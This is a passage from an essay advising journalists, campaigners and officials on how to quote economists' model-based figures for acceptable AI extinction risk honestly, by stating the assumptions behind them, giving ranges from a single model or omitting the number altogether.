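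The ranges in the experiments were also much narrower. In Kerr and colleagues' forecast, the top of the range was about three times the bottom, while Growiec and Prettner's limits for 30% growth run from about 0.001% to 45% as γ falls from 2 to 1. Readers may not take a range that wide as calmly.

More trust is not always better, either. These experiments measured whether people believed a number, not whether they understood it. Readers who learn that a figure depends on a hazard its author made up ought to trust it less as a guide to policy.

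### When the full version is too long

The obvious objection is that quoting the conditions takes too many words. The first invented sentence has 10 words and its correction has 71, which is too long for a headline, and many readers would stop before the end. A campaigner might add that people would ignore an accurate paragraph, while a short, shocking figure at least gets them to think about extinction.

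This is a good objection to putting every condition in every sentence. But a shorter version can leave out most of the conditions without pushing readers toward one side:

In one economist's model, society should accept either a one-in-three risk of extinction from AI or no risk at all, depending on the value chosen for an invented yearly risk.

At 24 words, this leaves out log utility, the growth rate and the value of life, so nobody could redo the calculation from it, and an article that used it as a headline would need to give those details further down. But it includes the contrary result, and readers can see that the number is not a forecast. When a figure has room for only one addition, the contrary result is usually a better choice than another technical condition.

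An official writing a briefing has less excuse for leaving out the conditions, because all the risks in Jones's first table fit in one sentence. At a 1% hazard they are 33%, 4% and 2% for γ of 1, 2 and 3, and at a 2% hazard they are all zero.

Campaigners can still quote the shocking figure honestly if they are criticizing the assumption behind it. They could argue that log utility must be a poor guide to extinction because it leads to accepting a one-in-three chance of it. Jones drew a similar conclusion about his own preferences. Campaigners who make this argument have to name log utility, and adding that other assumptions give much lower figures does not weaken their case.

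A range works better than a single figure when the writer has no reason to prefer one assumption over another. Both ends should come from the same model, with only one input changed. For example, "between 2% and 35%, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses its value" describes Jones's second model when AI brings only 10% growth. A range from 2% to 97% would combine one of Jones's cutoffs with one of Bostrom's, and readers couldn't tell that the first is the risk accepted for more wealth and the second the risk accepted for centuries of extra life.

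Giving no number is sometimes best. If a story is about how likely AI is to kill everyone, a tolerable-risk figure will probably mislead readers, however carefully the writer explains it. A writer who can't find the original table, or has no room for either the benefit or a contrary result, should also leave the figure out. The writer can still say that economists' models can support either refusing AI or accepting a large risk of extinction for it, depending on how dangerous AI is, how much people value extra wealth and whether AI would lengthen their lives.
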